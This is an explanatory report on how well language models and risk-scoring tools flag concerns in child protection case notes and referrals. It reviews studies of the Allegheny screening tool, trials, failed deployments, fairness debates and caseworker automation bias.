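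Testing the tool with questions written after reading the review would prove little, because someone who already knows about the grandmother's Saturday shifts will know to ask who is in the house on Saturday nights. Famous cases would also make a poor test. Newspapers covered the deaths of Arthur, Star and Sara in detail, so a language model may have learned the outcomes from its training data and might recognise the cases even with the names changed. Unpublished files from ordinary local cases would make a better test, although researchers would need permission to use them and a secure place to run the software.

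## What can a tool reliably flag in case notes?

Flagging tools are good at finding facts stated plainly in the notes, such as a positive drug test. They are much less reliable at judging whether a family is making progress. No published study appears to have tested whether they can recognise neglect that builds up over months, or a parent who is lying. The table lists common tasks from the best supported by evidence to the least.

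| Task | Example from the Whitlock case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missed deadlines | The October review is overdue. | Requires only a comparison of dates, if the dates are right |
| Stated facts | "Dean smelled of alcohol." | Several studies, with high precision for common facts |
| Named topics | A note is about domestic abuse. | Good for domestic violence, only spot checks for broader themes |
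| Change over time | Joanne has stopped going to her course. | Two studies, one with weak results and one with fairly good ones |
| Cumulative harm | Isla misses an appointment, then has no nappies, then an untreated rash. | No test found |
| Credibility and intent | Joanne says Dean has gone so that Ruth will stop asking. | No test found |

Deadlines are the easiest thing for a tool to flag reliably only when they have their own field in the database. If a client agreed during a visit to enrol on a course by the end of March, and the agreement is recorded only in the case note, a language model has to find it there. None of the studies below tested how well models do this.

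### Facts stated in plain words

The most detailed evidence is about drugs and alcohol. Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, used an OpenAI model small enough for an agency to run on its own computers. They gave it child protection investigation reports from a Midwestern US state, all already known to involve a substance problem. The model named the type of substance and quoted the words it relied on. A reviewer then checked about 100 flagged reports for each of seven types. All the alcohol and opioid flags were correct, as were 99% of those for cannabis and stimulants and 92% of those for sedatives. But only 56% of the hallucinogen flags and 35% of the inhalant flags were correct.

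Those two are rare among these families, and the words for them have other meanings. The model flagged a hallucinogen because a report mentioned acid, which someone had used to prepare crack cocaine for injection. Words like "gas", "spray" and "paint" also appear in ordinary descriptions of a home. A council could expect similar errors with any rare concern whose terms are also used to describe everyday family life.

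The researchers didn't measure recall for each substance, but they ran about 15,000 reports through the model twice with the same instructions, which gives some indication of it. The two runs agreed about stimulants 92.1% of the time, mostly on reports that didn't involve them. Of the 2,131 reports flagged for stimulants in at least one run, 484 (23%) were flagged in only one. If nearly all those flags were correct, as the precision figure suggests, an average run missed at least one stimulant report in nine. Alcohol flags were much more consistent, with only 4% of flagged reports differing between runs.

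Qi, Perron and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Achieve Large Language Model Performance*, compared 17 model set-ups on four tasks: finding substance problems, domestic violence, firearms and opioids in investigation summaries from Michigan. Each task had 500 summaries, half of them positive. The researchers measured agreement with the correct labels using Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that would occur by chance:

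kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because half of these summaries were positive, chance agreement was 50%, so a model that got 92% right would have a kappa of (0.92 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.84.

At its highest reasoning setting, the model Perron and colleagues later used gave an estimated 40 wrong answers in 500 for domestic violence. Its kappa was 0.93 for substance problems, 0.94 for firearms and 0.98 for opioids. The paper also reports recall of 95% to 99%, but this may be too high, because the published error rates imply fewer mistakes than the kappas do on three of the four tasks.

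The two best scores, for firearms and opioids, also came from the easiest kind of test, in which the correct labels came from word lists. A model can score well on that test by agreeing with the list, which doesn't show whether it would find an opioid problem that a caseworker described in other words. For domestic violence and substance problems, social work students had read and labelled the summaries, and their agreement with each other had kappas of 0.84 and 0.80.

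Earlier studies and studies in related fields found similar results. Perron and colleagues cite their group's 2024 study of four models, which detected substance problems with F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) of 89% to 95%. They also cite a 2025 study by Stoll and others, in which models were more consistent in classifying types of maltreatment than human reviewers were with each other. In health care, *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026) concluded that language models could help detect risks of suicide, partner violence and substance misuse under controlled conditions, but needed rigorous validation before clinical use.

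The child welfare results all come from formal reports and summaries. A caseworker writing up an investigation has already picked out the facts that matter and has a reason to state them clearly. Ruth's June note is a harder test because its one remark about breakfast appears among details about football.

### Is the family following its plan?

Moon and colleagues tried a tool on everyday case notes from a Canadian agency. The agency suspected that some families stayed involved with it for too long, and wanted to know whether software could track their progress.

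The researchers took 100 cases, 25 from each of four bands of case length. They used Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters that could run without sending the notes to an outside party. For each note, they gave the model an activity from the family's plan, such as a parent learning to control his anger, and asked for a yes or no answer on whether the note showed progress or work on it. They then compared its answers with the labels one researcher had given the 6,031 notes by hand.

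| Length of case | Agreement | Kappa | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision (calculated from the other figures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 145 days | 80.4% | 0.604 | 26.5% | 13.5% | 79% |
| 146 to 232 days | 78.2% | 0.550 | 32.4% | 13.5% | 77% |
| 233 to 387 days | 72.7% | 0.402 | 47.0% | 14.6% | 74% |
| 388 days or more | 73.0% | 0.470 | 38.2% | 13.4% | 65% |

The false negative rate, the share of relevant notes that the model missed, barely changed with case length, so recall stayed at about 85% to 87%. The false positive rate, the share of irrelevant notes that the model labelled as relevant, was much higher in longer cases.

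These false positives are the more worrying errors for safety, because in each one the tool counted a note about something else as work on the plan. In cases lasting 233 to 387 days, it did this with 47% of the notes unrelated to the plan. A manager using the tool to find families whose plans no longer covered their problems would therefore miss nearly half the evidence.

Longer cases were harder partly because children were often living away from home, so the notes also covered contact visits, court hearings and referrals to other services. The model also tended to label notes as relevant when they described new problems that weren't in the plan. Vague plans made this worse. If a family was supposed to "work toward enhancing their support system", the model labeled almost any mention of support as relevant.

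The researchers had also removed people's names to protect their privacy, so if the plan required the father to do something, the model might count a note in which someone else did it. A council's own tool would normally have the names and could avoid some of these errors. The model also missed relevant notes because it didn't recognise a hospital's initials or a local mental health term, and names wouldn't help with that.

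The instructions may have caused some errors too. The researchers had the model summarise each note first and then judge whether its own summary showed progress. They did this so that differences in layout would matter less, and they chose these instructions after trying several versions. But a summary can leave out a brief remark. The model still had the full note in its input when it answered, so it is unclear how many errors this step caused.

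It is also unclear how well a person would do. The study gives no figure for agreement between two people labelling the same notes independently, and managers and frontline staff could differ over cases such as the caseworker's reluctant mediation between two parents. A kappa of 0.402 is poor, but two experienced caseworkers might also fall short of 1, which is perfect agreement.

In a second task, the same model matched notes to broad themes such as "Medical/Mental Health". Two of the researchers spot-checked the results, so there is no error rate for this task. Agency staff found some themes too broad to act on. "Medical/Mental Health", for example, covered both counselling and addiction. Moon and colleagues also describe work by Nelson and others with homelessness caseworkers, who valued software that summarises case notes because it could help them tailor services to each client. This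 suggests there is demand for such tools, but it doesn't show that they are accurate.

### When flags become a ranking

An agency might want to add up the labels to see which families have strayed furthest from their plans. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026) did this in *The Accuracy Trap* with 37,201 notes from 583 families. They labeled the notes with the same Llama model and scored each family by the share of its notes that didn't show progress.

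The model's errors can distort such a score. In the 100 hand-labelled cases, the published rates imply that about 47% of notes in the shortest cases and 55% in the longest were unrelated to the plan. The model's labels would put those shares at 42% and 40%, so the longest cases, which the agency most wanted to understand, would no longer stand out.

The three researchers are concerned with a different problem, which would remain even if the scores were accurate. Families served by inner Toronto teams had an average score of 0.443, against 0.385 for outer Toronto. If the agency can give extra help to only a few families, it chooses from the top of the ranking, where a small difference between averages has a large effect. They calculate that the ratio between two groups' chances of selection grows roughly in proportion to:

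exp(t × ρ × Δ)

Here t is the cut-off, ρ is how accurately the scores rank people, and Δ is the gap between the groups. The simulation uses two equal groups whose averages differ by half a standard deviation. With perfectly accurate scores, someone in the higher-scoring group is 1.5 times as likely to be chosen as someone in the other group when there is help for half of everyone, 2.4 times as likely when there is help for a tenth, and nearly 4 times as likely when there is help for one in a hundred.

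Whether that is unfair depends on why the gap exists. If the inner Toronto families really are in more difficulty, choosing more of them may be right. But if their notes differ only because their teams have more court work, ranking the notes more accurately would send help to the wrong places more consistently.

### Judgements that need more than one note

The most encouraging evidence on change over time comes from Switzerland. In *Reasoning Language Models for complex assessments tasks*, Stoll, Perron and colleagues (2026) used models to assess whether mothers and fathers had cooperated with child protection services in Zurich. The models worked from reports that social workers wrote roughly every two years, averaging 1,300 words. A parent might be hostile at the start of a report and cooperative by the end, so the assessment had to account for both and for how the parent's cooperation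 had developed.

On a sample of 100 reports that two experts had also judged, the largest model was right 89% of the time, compared with 80% for an earlier method that searched for relevant passages first. The earlier method failed to reconcile contradictory statements or follow changes over the period, which are weaknesses to expect from search. The new method also used a different model, so reading the full report may not explain the whole improvement.

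The model was right about 93% of mothers but only 85% of fathers. The experts showed a similar difference. Research that Stoll and colleagues cite finds that social workers contact mothers earlier and more often, and that files contain less detail about fathers. A tool can't make up for that, and in the Whitlock case Owen most needs to know about the man.

These results are better than the Canadian ones, but the Zurich models had an easier document to read because a social worker had already brought two years of events together in five pages. In Isla's file, the signs of possible neglect are scattered across three months of notes. A tool that reads the whole file might connect them. To test this, researchers would need files in which experienced caseworkers had agreed that harm was building up, and similar files in which it wasn't.

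Credibility is even harder to assess. Stoll and colleagues told their models to use only what the reports explicitly documented. That is sensible, but a tool following this rule can be misled by what social workers call disguised compliance, when a parent appears to cooperate in order to hide opposition. Joanne keeps every appointment and is polite to Ruth, so a tool would probably label her cooperative. It could flag that the health visitor's letter contradicts her, but the contradiction doesn't show whether Joanne lied, was frightened of Dean or had let him in that one morning. Testing whether a tool can judge credibility would require cases in which later evidence established what had happened.

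Newer models have probably improved on some of these results. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and the Canadian study used a version that was small even then. In Qi and colleagues' tests, letting another small model reason before it answered raised its kappa for domestic violence from 0.60 to 0.74. A current model would probably recognise more local terms and keep better track of which parent did what. The agency would still have to decide whether reluctant mediation counts as progress. Running a current model on the same 6,031 notes would show how much of the problem came from the older model.

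### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate tool produces many false alarms when critical information is rare. Suppose 20 of a service's 1,000 notes hold critical information. A tool with 90% recall finds 18 of them and misses 2. If its specificity is also 90%, it wrongly flags 10% of the other 980 notes, which makes 98 false alarms. Only 18 of its 116 flags are right, a precision of about 16%.

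The general formula is:

precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

The base rate, b, is the share of notes that hold critical information, here 2%. If half the notes held critical information, as half the summaries did in Qi and colleagues' tests, the same tool would have a precision of 90%. A supplier could truthfully quote that figure to a council, but with a base rate of 2%, five of every six flags would be wrong. Before accepting any precision figure, the council needs to know how common the concern was in the supplier's test.

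A tool with 16% precision can still be useful. About one flagged note in six matters, compared with one in 50 across all the notes. At 250 words a note and 200 words a minute, reading all 1,000 notes would take about 21 hours, while reading the 116 flagged ones would take less than two and a half.

The next table shows what other thresholds might do. The recall and specificity figures are assumptions, but the pattern is typical.

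| Threshold | Recall | Specificity | Critical notes found | Critical notes missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 75% | 19 | 1 | 245 | 7% |
| Medium | 90% | 90% | 18 | 2 | 98 | 16% |
| High | 70% | 98% | 14 | 6 | 20 | 41% |
| Very high | 50% | 99.5% | 10 | 10 | 5 | 67% |

Lowering the threshold from medium to low finds one more critical note but adds 147 false alarms, which take about three hours to read. That reading is worthwhile if the extra note is the record of Dean breaking a girl's wrist. Raising the threshold to high instead removes 78 false alarms but loses four critical notes. Caseworkers would notice the shorter list at once, but it might be months before anyone noticed the lost notes, so complaints from staff will tend to push the threshold up.

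A language model that answers only yes or no, like the one in the Canadian study, has no threshold to adjust, but changing the wording of the question has much the same effect. "Is there any sign, however slight, that Dean has been at the house?" should produce more flags than "Is there clear evidence that Dean has been at the house?" Whoever writes the question is therefore deciding, perhaps without realising it, how many critical notes the service is prepared to miss.

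### What does the absence of a flag mean?

At the medium threshold, the tool leaves 884 notes unflagged, and only 2 of them contain critical information. A single unflagged note is therefore unlikely to contain any. But Owen wants to know whether a family is safe, and the absence of a flag is much weaker evidence of that.

Suppose he thinks there is a 20% chance that Dean is living in the house again. He runs the tool over the file and gets no flag. Assume that it raises no flag for 90% of families in which the man really has left. If it would flag 90% of families in which he has come back, Owen can lower his estimate to about 3%. But if the signs are indirect and it would flag only 30% of those families, the calculation is:

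(0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 16%

In that case, Owen has learned almost nothing from the tool. He can't tell which figure applies, because the high recall in published studies comes from plainly stated facts, and a note that a man was making breakfast doesn't plainly state where he lives. A tool is probably most likely to miss real danger in the families where caseworkers also find it hardest to spot.

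The tool also cannot flag what nobody recorded. Lukmanjaya's (2025) commentary on research with child protection records, *Leveraging AI to Investigate Child Maltreatment Text Narratives*, warns that caseworkers describe maltreatment in different terms and sometimes leave it out.

The Zurich study shows how easily missing information can look like good news. The models originally chose among three answers: a lack of cooperation, cooperation, or no evidence either way. The expert reviewers found it hard to separate the last two, partly because social workers tend to write about parents who resist and mention cooperation only in passing. For their main analysis, the researchers therefore combined them into one category, meaning that the report documented no lack of cooperation. That was reasonable for counting problems across thousands of cases. On Owen's screen, the same category would cover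 both a father who came to every meeting and a father nobody had ever spoken to.

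## What happened when agencies used risk scores to sort referrals?

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, started showing its call screeners a risk score from 1 to 20 when somebody reported that a child might be neglected. Call screeners decide which referrals lead to an investigation, much like the duty worker in the Whitlock case. The score comes from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the first automated model to support these decisions in child protection and probably the most studied.

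Screeners have a few minutes per referral, and they miss a lot. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) calculated from Californian investigations between 2014 and 2019 that most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had an earlier report that nobody investigated.

### How a screening score works

Pennsylvania requires an investigation whenever someone alleges abuse, so the bruise on Callum's arm would have led to one even without a score. A call about Isla's untreated rash would allege neglect, so the screener could choose whether to investigate. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, published by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan in July 2026, describes how the screener then reads the allegation and the family's history before running the tool.

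The tool collects what the county already holds on everyone named in the referral, here Joanne, Dean and both children. It draws on earlier referrals, birth records, and records from the courts, the jail and other county services. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) put the number of data elements in the hundreds, and race isn't one of them.

The model adds up weighted items, much like the simple classifier for case notes. Its developers set the weights using old referrals with known outcomes. Since late 2018 they have used a method called LASSO, which looks for the weights that minimise:

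error in predicting past outcomes + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Each w is a weight, and λ controls how heavily the method penalises large weights. The penalty pushes the weights of uninformative items to zero, so the score might include Dean's time in jail but not the family's last change of address.

Each child in the home gets a score, but the screener sees only the highest. If it is above 17 and there is a child of 16 or under, she sees a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of a number. The referral then goes to investigation by default, and a supervisor has to approve any decision to drop it. A similar notice recommends no investigation for some low-scoring families with older children, but staff can ignore it without approval. For all other families, the screener sees the number and decides for herself whether to refer them for investigation. The investigator who later visits the home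 never sees the score, so it can't directly influence what he finds.

Screeners could already look up most of this information before 2016, but the county gave them little guidance on how to use it and couldn't tell whether they had looked at it. Screeners also rarely learned what happened to the families they had screened out.

### Predicting removal instead of harm

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years. The model actually estimates something narrower, the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

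Removal is a proxy outcome, a recorded event that stands in for the one people care about. Developers need a proxy because nobody records most harm to children. Grimon and Mills, whose trial used a similar model, defend removal as one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's own data. But a removal depends on a court and a caseworker as well as on the child's situation:

P(removal) = P(harm) × P(removal if harmed) + P(no harm) × P(removal if not harmed)

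Suppose that 20% of the children reported in each of two neighbourhoods are being harmed. In the first, the authorities remove 50% of the harmed children and 2% of the others, or 11.6% of all the reported children. In the second, where families have more contact with the police, they remove 70% and 4%, or 17.2% overall. A model trained on these removals will rate the risk to children in the second neighbourhood as about one and a half times as high, although the same share of them are being harmed. Testing the model against later removals won't reveal the problem, because the test data contain the same difference.

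The proxy also misses harm that doesn't lead to a child's removal. If Dean hurts Callum and then moves out, Callum stays with Joanne and appears in the training data as a child who turned out to be safe. The weights can also go out of date, for instance if a county starts paying for more help at home and the courts remove fewer children as a result.

### Did the Allegheny tool improve decisions?

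Allegheny County commissioned two evaluations from Stanford University. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) examined the first version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*. The county announced in *Impact Evaluation on Allegheny Family Screening Tool Released* (2019) that screening had become more accurate. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the evaluation had limited power to detect effects, and the gains in accuracy it found were mainly for White children.

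The second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), compared about 20,000 children referred in the 17 months from October 2019 with about 31,000 referred before the county had any score. The share of neglect referrals that led to an investigation rose by 2 percentage points, almost entirely among those with the highest scores. Among investigated children, removals within 180 days fell by 2.7 points. They also fell by 1.5 points after abuse referrals, where the score plays no part, so the tool might explain about 1.2 points of the drop.

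Even that is uncertain, because the county changed other policies at the same time and the COVID-19 pandemic began five months into the later period. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince say they can't fully separate the tool's effect from either. The share of investigated families whom the county accepted for services also fell by 8 percentage points, which looks odd if the tool was finding families in greater need. The policy changes may account for part of that drop.

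Rittenhouse and colleagues ended their study period at September 2019 to exclude the pandemic. They compared a total of 79,725 neglect referrals from before and after the tool was introduced, and counted two kinds of error. The table shows their rates converted to numbers per 1,000 referrals.

| What happened to the referral | Black children, before | Black children, after | White children, before | White children, after |
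|---|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation, then a removal within six months | 30 | 27 | 15 | 12 |
| Investigation, but no substantiated allegation | 248 | 202 | 217 | 178 |
| Investigation, but no removal within six months | 428 | 412 | 370 | 356 |

All six figures improved. Missed cases fell by 22% for White children and 11% for Black children, but the absolute drop was the same for both groups, about three per 1,000 referrals. The drop came from the highest-scoring referrals, which suggests that the default to investigate caused much of it. In that group, investigations that didn't lead to a removal became more common, so some families were investigated who previously would not have been.

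Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool and still work with the county. A simple comparison over time can't rule out other causes, but unfounded investigations rose among abuse referrals over the same years, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the fall in the table. Abuse referrals couldn't provide a similar check for missed cases, because the county investigates all of them.

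### A randomised trial

Grimon and Mills ran a much stronger test in another American county. They don't name it, but its hospital data came from Colorado. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five workers met to discuss new referrals. They sent an investigator in about 30% of cases. For families chosen at random, the team could open a score from 1 to 20 that predicted removal within two years. The trial covered 4,681 cases and about 170 workers. Nobody had to open the score or follow it, but the teams consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where they could.

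Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury afterwards. The overall rate of investigation didn't change, so the teams were choosing different families rather than more of them. Grimon and Mills used hospital data for their main outcome, which largely avoids judging child protection by its own decisions. Hospital data are still a proxy, and a poor one for neglect that doesn't lead to a hospital admission. Severe injuries are also rare, so the result probably depends on a small number of children.

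Having the tool did not make teams more likely to investigate high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills analysed the meeting notes and found that teams with the score paid more attention to who was in the family and what had changed. They suggest that workers with the score didn't have to search through a family's history, so they had more time to think about the new allegation.

That explanation is less certain than the fall in injuries, but it makes sense. A mother might have a high score because of problems that ended years ago. A family with almost no record might have had a violent man move in last week, and only the caller can tell the team about him. The benefits were concentrated in complicated referrals, including those where workers had written that they were unsure.

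Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if decisions had been based on the score alone. Teams that had the score probably did better on both safety and fairness than the score alone would have. This result comes from a simulation because the county couldn't legally or practically leave the decisions to an algorithm.

### Tools that failed or never reached the front line

Illinois used a system called Rapid Safety Feedback to identify the children most likely to die or suffer serious injury. The *Chicago Tribune* reported in December 2017 that the system had given more than 4,000 children a probability of 90% or higher, yet had failed to flag some children who then died. If those probabilities had been right, at least 3,600 of the children given them would have died or been seriously injured. Caseworkers couldn't respond to that many alerts, and the state's child welfare agency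 ended the contract.

Los Angeles County tested a model called AURA on past cases before using it. The model identified many of the children who had died or come to severe harm, but about 95% of its highest-risk flags were false alarms, and the county dropped it. AURA tried to predict very rare events, for which even an accurate model raises mostly false alarms. Los Angeles later piloted a different model with the researchers behind the Allegheny tool. The later model ranks open investigations so that supervisors can look more closely at some of them, but it doesn't decide who is investigated.

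In New Zealand, Rhema Vaithianathan, who later led the Allegheny team, had developed a model to predict maltreatment among children whose families received benefits. Officials proposed scoring newborns and following them for two years, without acting on the scores, to see whether the predictions came true. In 2015 the social development minister, Anne Tolley, stopped the study, writing that the children were "not lab rats". Her objection shows why these models are hard to validate. Researchers can test a prediction best if nobody acts on it, but few people would accept leaving a child in apparent danger for the sake of a test. New Zealand did not go on to give frontline workers a score.

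According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, Oregon halted its algorithm over concerns that it would disproportionately affect Black families, and California's state social services department abandoned its plans partly for the same reason.

England's most public test came in 2020, when What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre, built 24 models to predict eight outcomes using data from four councils. It used a measure called average precision, which combines the precision of a model's flags at every threshold:

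average precision = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

CYP Now's *Machine learning in children’s services* reports that the researchers set an average precision of 0.65 as the minimum for success, and none of the 24 models reached it. The centre that tested the models reported that they missed about four out of five children at risk on average, and that about six in ten of their flags were wrong. Oxford University Department of Education's *New report on ethics of machine learning techniques in children’s social care* describes a review that had warned that poor data may lead to missed risks and needless assessments.

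Ten of the models scored above 0.65 on another common measure, the AUC. This is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen child who is at risk above a randomly chosen child who isn't. The researchers called these scores an "easy win" because they mostly reflected success with children who weren't at risk. A council that sees only a supplier's AUC could buy a model that misses most of the children it is meant to find.

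The 0.65 threshold was demanding compared with random guessing. If 5% of children are at risk, a model that guesses at random has an average precision of about 0.05, so one that scores 0.40 does far better and still fails. The English models also had less data than Allegheny's, which can draw on jail, court and health records across a whole county. The results show that these models weren't good enough to use with the data they had, but not whether richer data would help.

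Wajid Shafiq, chief executive of the supplier Xantura, made a similar point, stressing the range of data in his company's live systems. Michael Sanders, who ran the research centre, had said in Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* that anyone who claimed the technology worked should publish how effective their models were. That seems right, particularly since Hackney council in London had stopped using Xantura's system in 2019.

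Allegheny's tool is the only one of these clearly still in use in 2026. The county describes it as part of current practice and helps other places that are considering similar tools. It is less clear whether the Colorado and Los Angeles tools are still in use.

### Are scores fairer than screeners?

Critics of the Allegheny score point out that it learns from the records of a system that already treats families unequally. It also has the most data on people who depend on public services. If a mother gets counselling at a county clinic, the county may have a record of it, but it has no record of a richer mother's visits to a private therapist. In 2023 the Associated Press reported that the tool had used disability-related data, including records of mental health treatment, so seeking help could raise a parent's score.

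In their study of case notes, Moon and colleagues cite two audits of child welfare models, by Gerchick and others and by Moreau and others, which found that the models used protected characteristics and racially biased data. They also cite Saxena and others, who found that some tools predicted risk from how cooperative a family had been with caseworkers. A family that only pretended to cooperate (disguised compliance) could therefore get a lower risk score.

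Critics cite a 2022 study of the Allegheny tool by Cheng and others, which found that the gap between the shares of Black and White children investigated would have been 20 percentage points if the county had followed the score alone. The gap was 9 points with screeners making the decisions.

Supporters reply that the fair comparison is with screeners who have no score. Before Allegheny adopted the tool, its investigation rate was 10.9 percentage points higher for referrals about Black children than for those about White children. A gap of 6.4 points remained after Rittenhouse and colleagues adjusted for the details of the referral and for the score itself. Supporters also cite research by Baron and others in Michigan, where calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about White children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Call screeners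 accounted for up to 19% of that difference.

The supporters' best result is that after the tool was introduced, the overall gap in investigations shrank by 3.3 points and the gap in removals within three months shrank by 1.7 points, about half its earlier size. The estimate for removals is fairly uncertain because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The gap in investigations widened again in later years, although the improvement lasted among the highest-scoring referrals.

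Both sides' numbers can be right. A score that would produce a wider racial gap than screeners if used alone can still narrow the gap when screeners use it. Screeners had been investigating Black families more readily than White families with the same score. Once a high score triggered an investigation by default, more high-scoring White families were investigated. In the highest-scoring group, the racial gap fell by 6 points, or 65%. Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the score-only comparison as purely theoretical, since the county never meant the tool to work without people. But the comparison would matter in practice if an agency cut its screening staff and left the rest too busy to disagree with the score.

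The results of the Colorado trial were in the same direction as those from Allegheny, but less certain. Teams with the score investigated low-scoring Black children less often, with no clear sign of extra harm to them. However, Black children made up only 4% of the sample. Gaps in harm by ethnicity, gender and income roughly halved, but none of those changes was statistically significant.

The evidence on race from Allegheny favours screeners who had the score over screeners who didn't. It doesn't show that the score is unbiased, and the same default rule might have a different effect where screeners had been passing over different families. The case against the tools on disability is based on the data they use, and neither the Allegheny study nor the Colorado trial reports a test of it. Income is the closest either came to measuring dependence on public services. A county could run the same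 before-and-after comparison for parents with a disability if its records identify them.

### When there is too little help to go round

Most of these studies assume that a more accurate ranking is better for families. *The Accuracy Trap*, published in August 2026, questions that assumption for services that can help only a few people. Moon and colleagues argue that ranking errors work like an accidental lottery, giving people from a lower-scoring group some chance of selection, and that this chance shrinks as the ranking becomes more precise.

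In a test on the Toronto families' case-note scores, families in inner and outer Toronto would have fairly similar chances of getting a place if the agency could help three-quarters of them. If it had room for only one in twenty, families in inner Toronto would be almost three times as likely to get one as those in outer Toronto (9.1% compared with 3.2%).

Those percentages amount to about 16 families from inner Toronto and 13 from outer Toronto, so a difference of a few families would change the ratio a lot. If the scores in both areas had followed bell curves of equal width, the difference in averages would produce a ratio of only about 1.7. The rest probably comes from the shape of the real scores and from chance. The pattern was steadier in a much larger set of American breast cancer records, ranked by predicted risk of death. If there were places for 5% of patients, 8.8% of Black patients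 and 4.5% of White patients would get one.

Whether such a gap is fair also depends on what selection leads to. Most people would want extra treatment to favour Black patients, who died of breast cancer more often in these records, but they would judge the same ratio very differently if a high rank led to an intrusive investigation. Moon and colleagues say that their result holds whether selection helps or hurts people.

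The researchers suggest sorting families into broad bands and drawing lots within a band. How many places this would take from families in serious danger depends on what the score can distinguish. Suppose 10 of 100 families are in serious danger and there are 5 places. A lottery among all 100 would give families in danger half a place on average, while a perfect ranking would give them all 5. But if the score can reliably identify the 10 and can't tell them apart, a lottery among those 10 also gives every place to a family in danger, and no family misses out because of a meaningless difference in score. The researchers also propose that agencies calculate how unequal selection would become if budgets shrank, though neither measure would add any places.

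### From fixed scores to language models

A council might now ask a language model to read referrals and rank them by urgency. The Allegheny experience suggests that how the council uses the ranking could matter as much as the ranking itself. Software that opens an investigation by default for the top group will probably change decisions more than software that only displays a label.

The proxy problem also arises, and is harder to deal with, when a language model is told to "rank these referrals by urgency". The Allegheny model predicts a stated outcome, so anyone can criticise that choice and check the predictions. The instruction to rank by urgency doesn't specify an outcome, so the language model relies on some idea of urgency drawn from its training and the wording of the prompt. The council can't check the ranking until it has decided what urgent cases should have in common.

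Validation is also difficult because a prediction about the next two years takes two years to check, and the model may change before then. Even Allegheny had this problem. It introduced a new model in November 2018, updated it in January 2019 and had a third version in place by July. Rittenhouse and colleagues solved this by applying the third version to referrals as far back as 2013, which they could do because the old data and the formula still existed.

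A supplier may change a language model, or a manager may change its prompt, within a week. By the time the outcomes are known, the council may have used dozens of versions. It could run the current version on old referrals, as the researchers did in Allegheny, but only if it had kept each file as it stood on the day of the call. Otherwise the file might mention the removal that the model was supposed to predict. The council would also have to keep that exact version of the model available, which is easier if it runs the model on its own computers than if it uses one through a supplier.

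A language model has one advantage over the older scores in that it can read the allegation. The Allegheny tool works from linked records and doesn't use what the caller has just described. A language model might therefore be better at spotting danger in a family with no history. But reading the allegation could also remove the division of labour that seems to have helped in Colorado, where workers concentrated on the new report while the score covered the past. A model that reads the same call as the screener may reach the same conclusion and repeat her mistakes.

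The Colorado design would also work for testing a language model. A council could show staff the model's ranking for a random half of referrals and compare injuries treated in hospital between the two halves, without first agreeing on what the model was predicting. It would have to keep the model and prompt unchanged until it had enough referrals, or it would be measuring the average effect of several tools.

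## Do caseworkers catch the tools' mistakes?

Call screeners in Allegheny County often made sensible decisions even when the risk score they saw was wrong. Doctors checking AI-written text have done worse, catching only a quarter to a third of the errors in one test. No published study appears to have tested social workers in this way.

The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A caseworker may accept a wrong statement, as Ruth did when she approved "Dean is drinking again". She may also fail to look for something because the output omits it. If Owen's summary leaves out the health visitor's letter, he may assume nobody has seen Dean at the house. The best-known example of this failure to look is pilots in highly automated cockpits, who can come to rely on alerts instead of watching for trouble themselves.

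People can also trust software too little. After seeing it make a mistake, they may ignore it even where it is more accurate than they are. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, and it would lead Owen to dismiss a correct flag because last week's flags were wrong.

### When the Allegheny score was wrong

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used a fault in the first version of the Allegheny tool. Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero, so the score could miss a family's earlier contacts with child protection. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, but a few were off by more than 12 points on the 20-point scale. The researchers calculated what each score should have been and compared it with the displayed score and the screener's decision. The study covers 11,802 referrals in which the screener was free to choose.

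Among families shown a score of 11 to 15, screeners ordered investigations of almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. If screeners had relied on the score alone, the two rates would have been the same. Of the families they visited, investigators accepted for services more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Families whose correct score was in the top band were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the screener saw.

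Screeners were not as good at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the referrals that the tool labelled for investigation by default and 57% of those it labelled by mistake, compared with about 45% of referrals overall. The wrong label may have caused some of the extra investigations, but many of the mislabelled families probably had fairly high scores even after correction.

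The type of fault may explain the difference. When the score counted an earlier investigation as zero, a screener could see that investigation in the records, but she had no such obvious evidence of the error when a score was too high.

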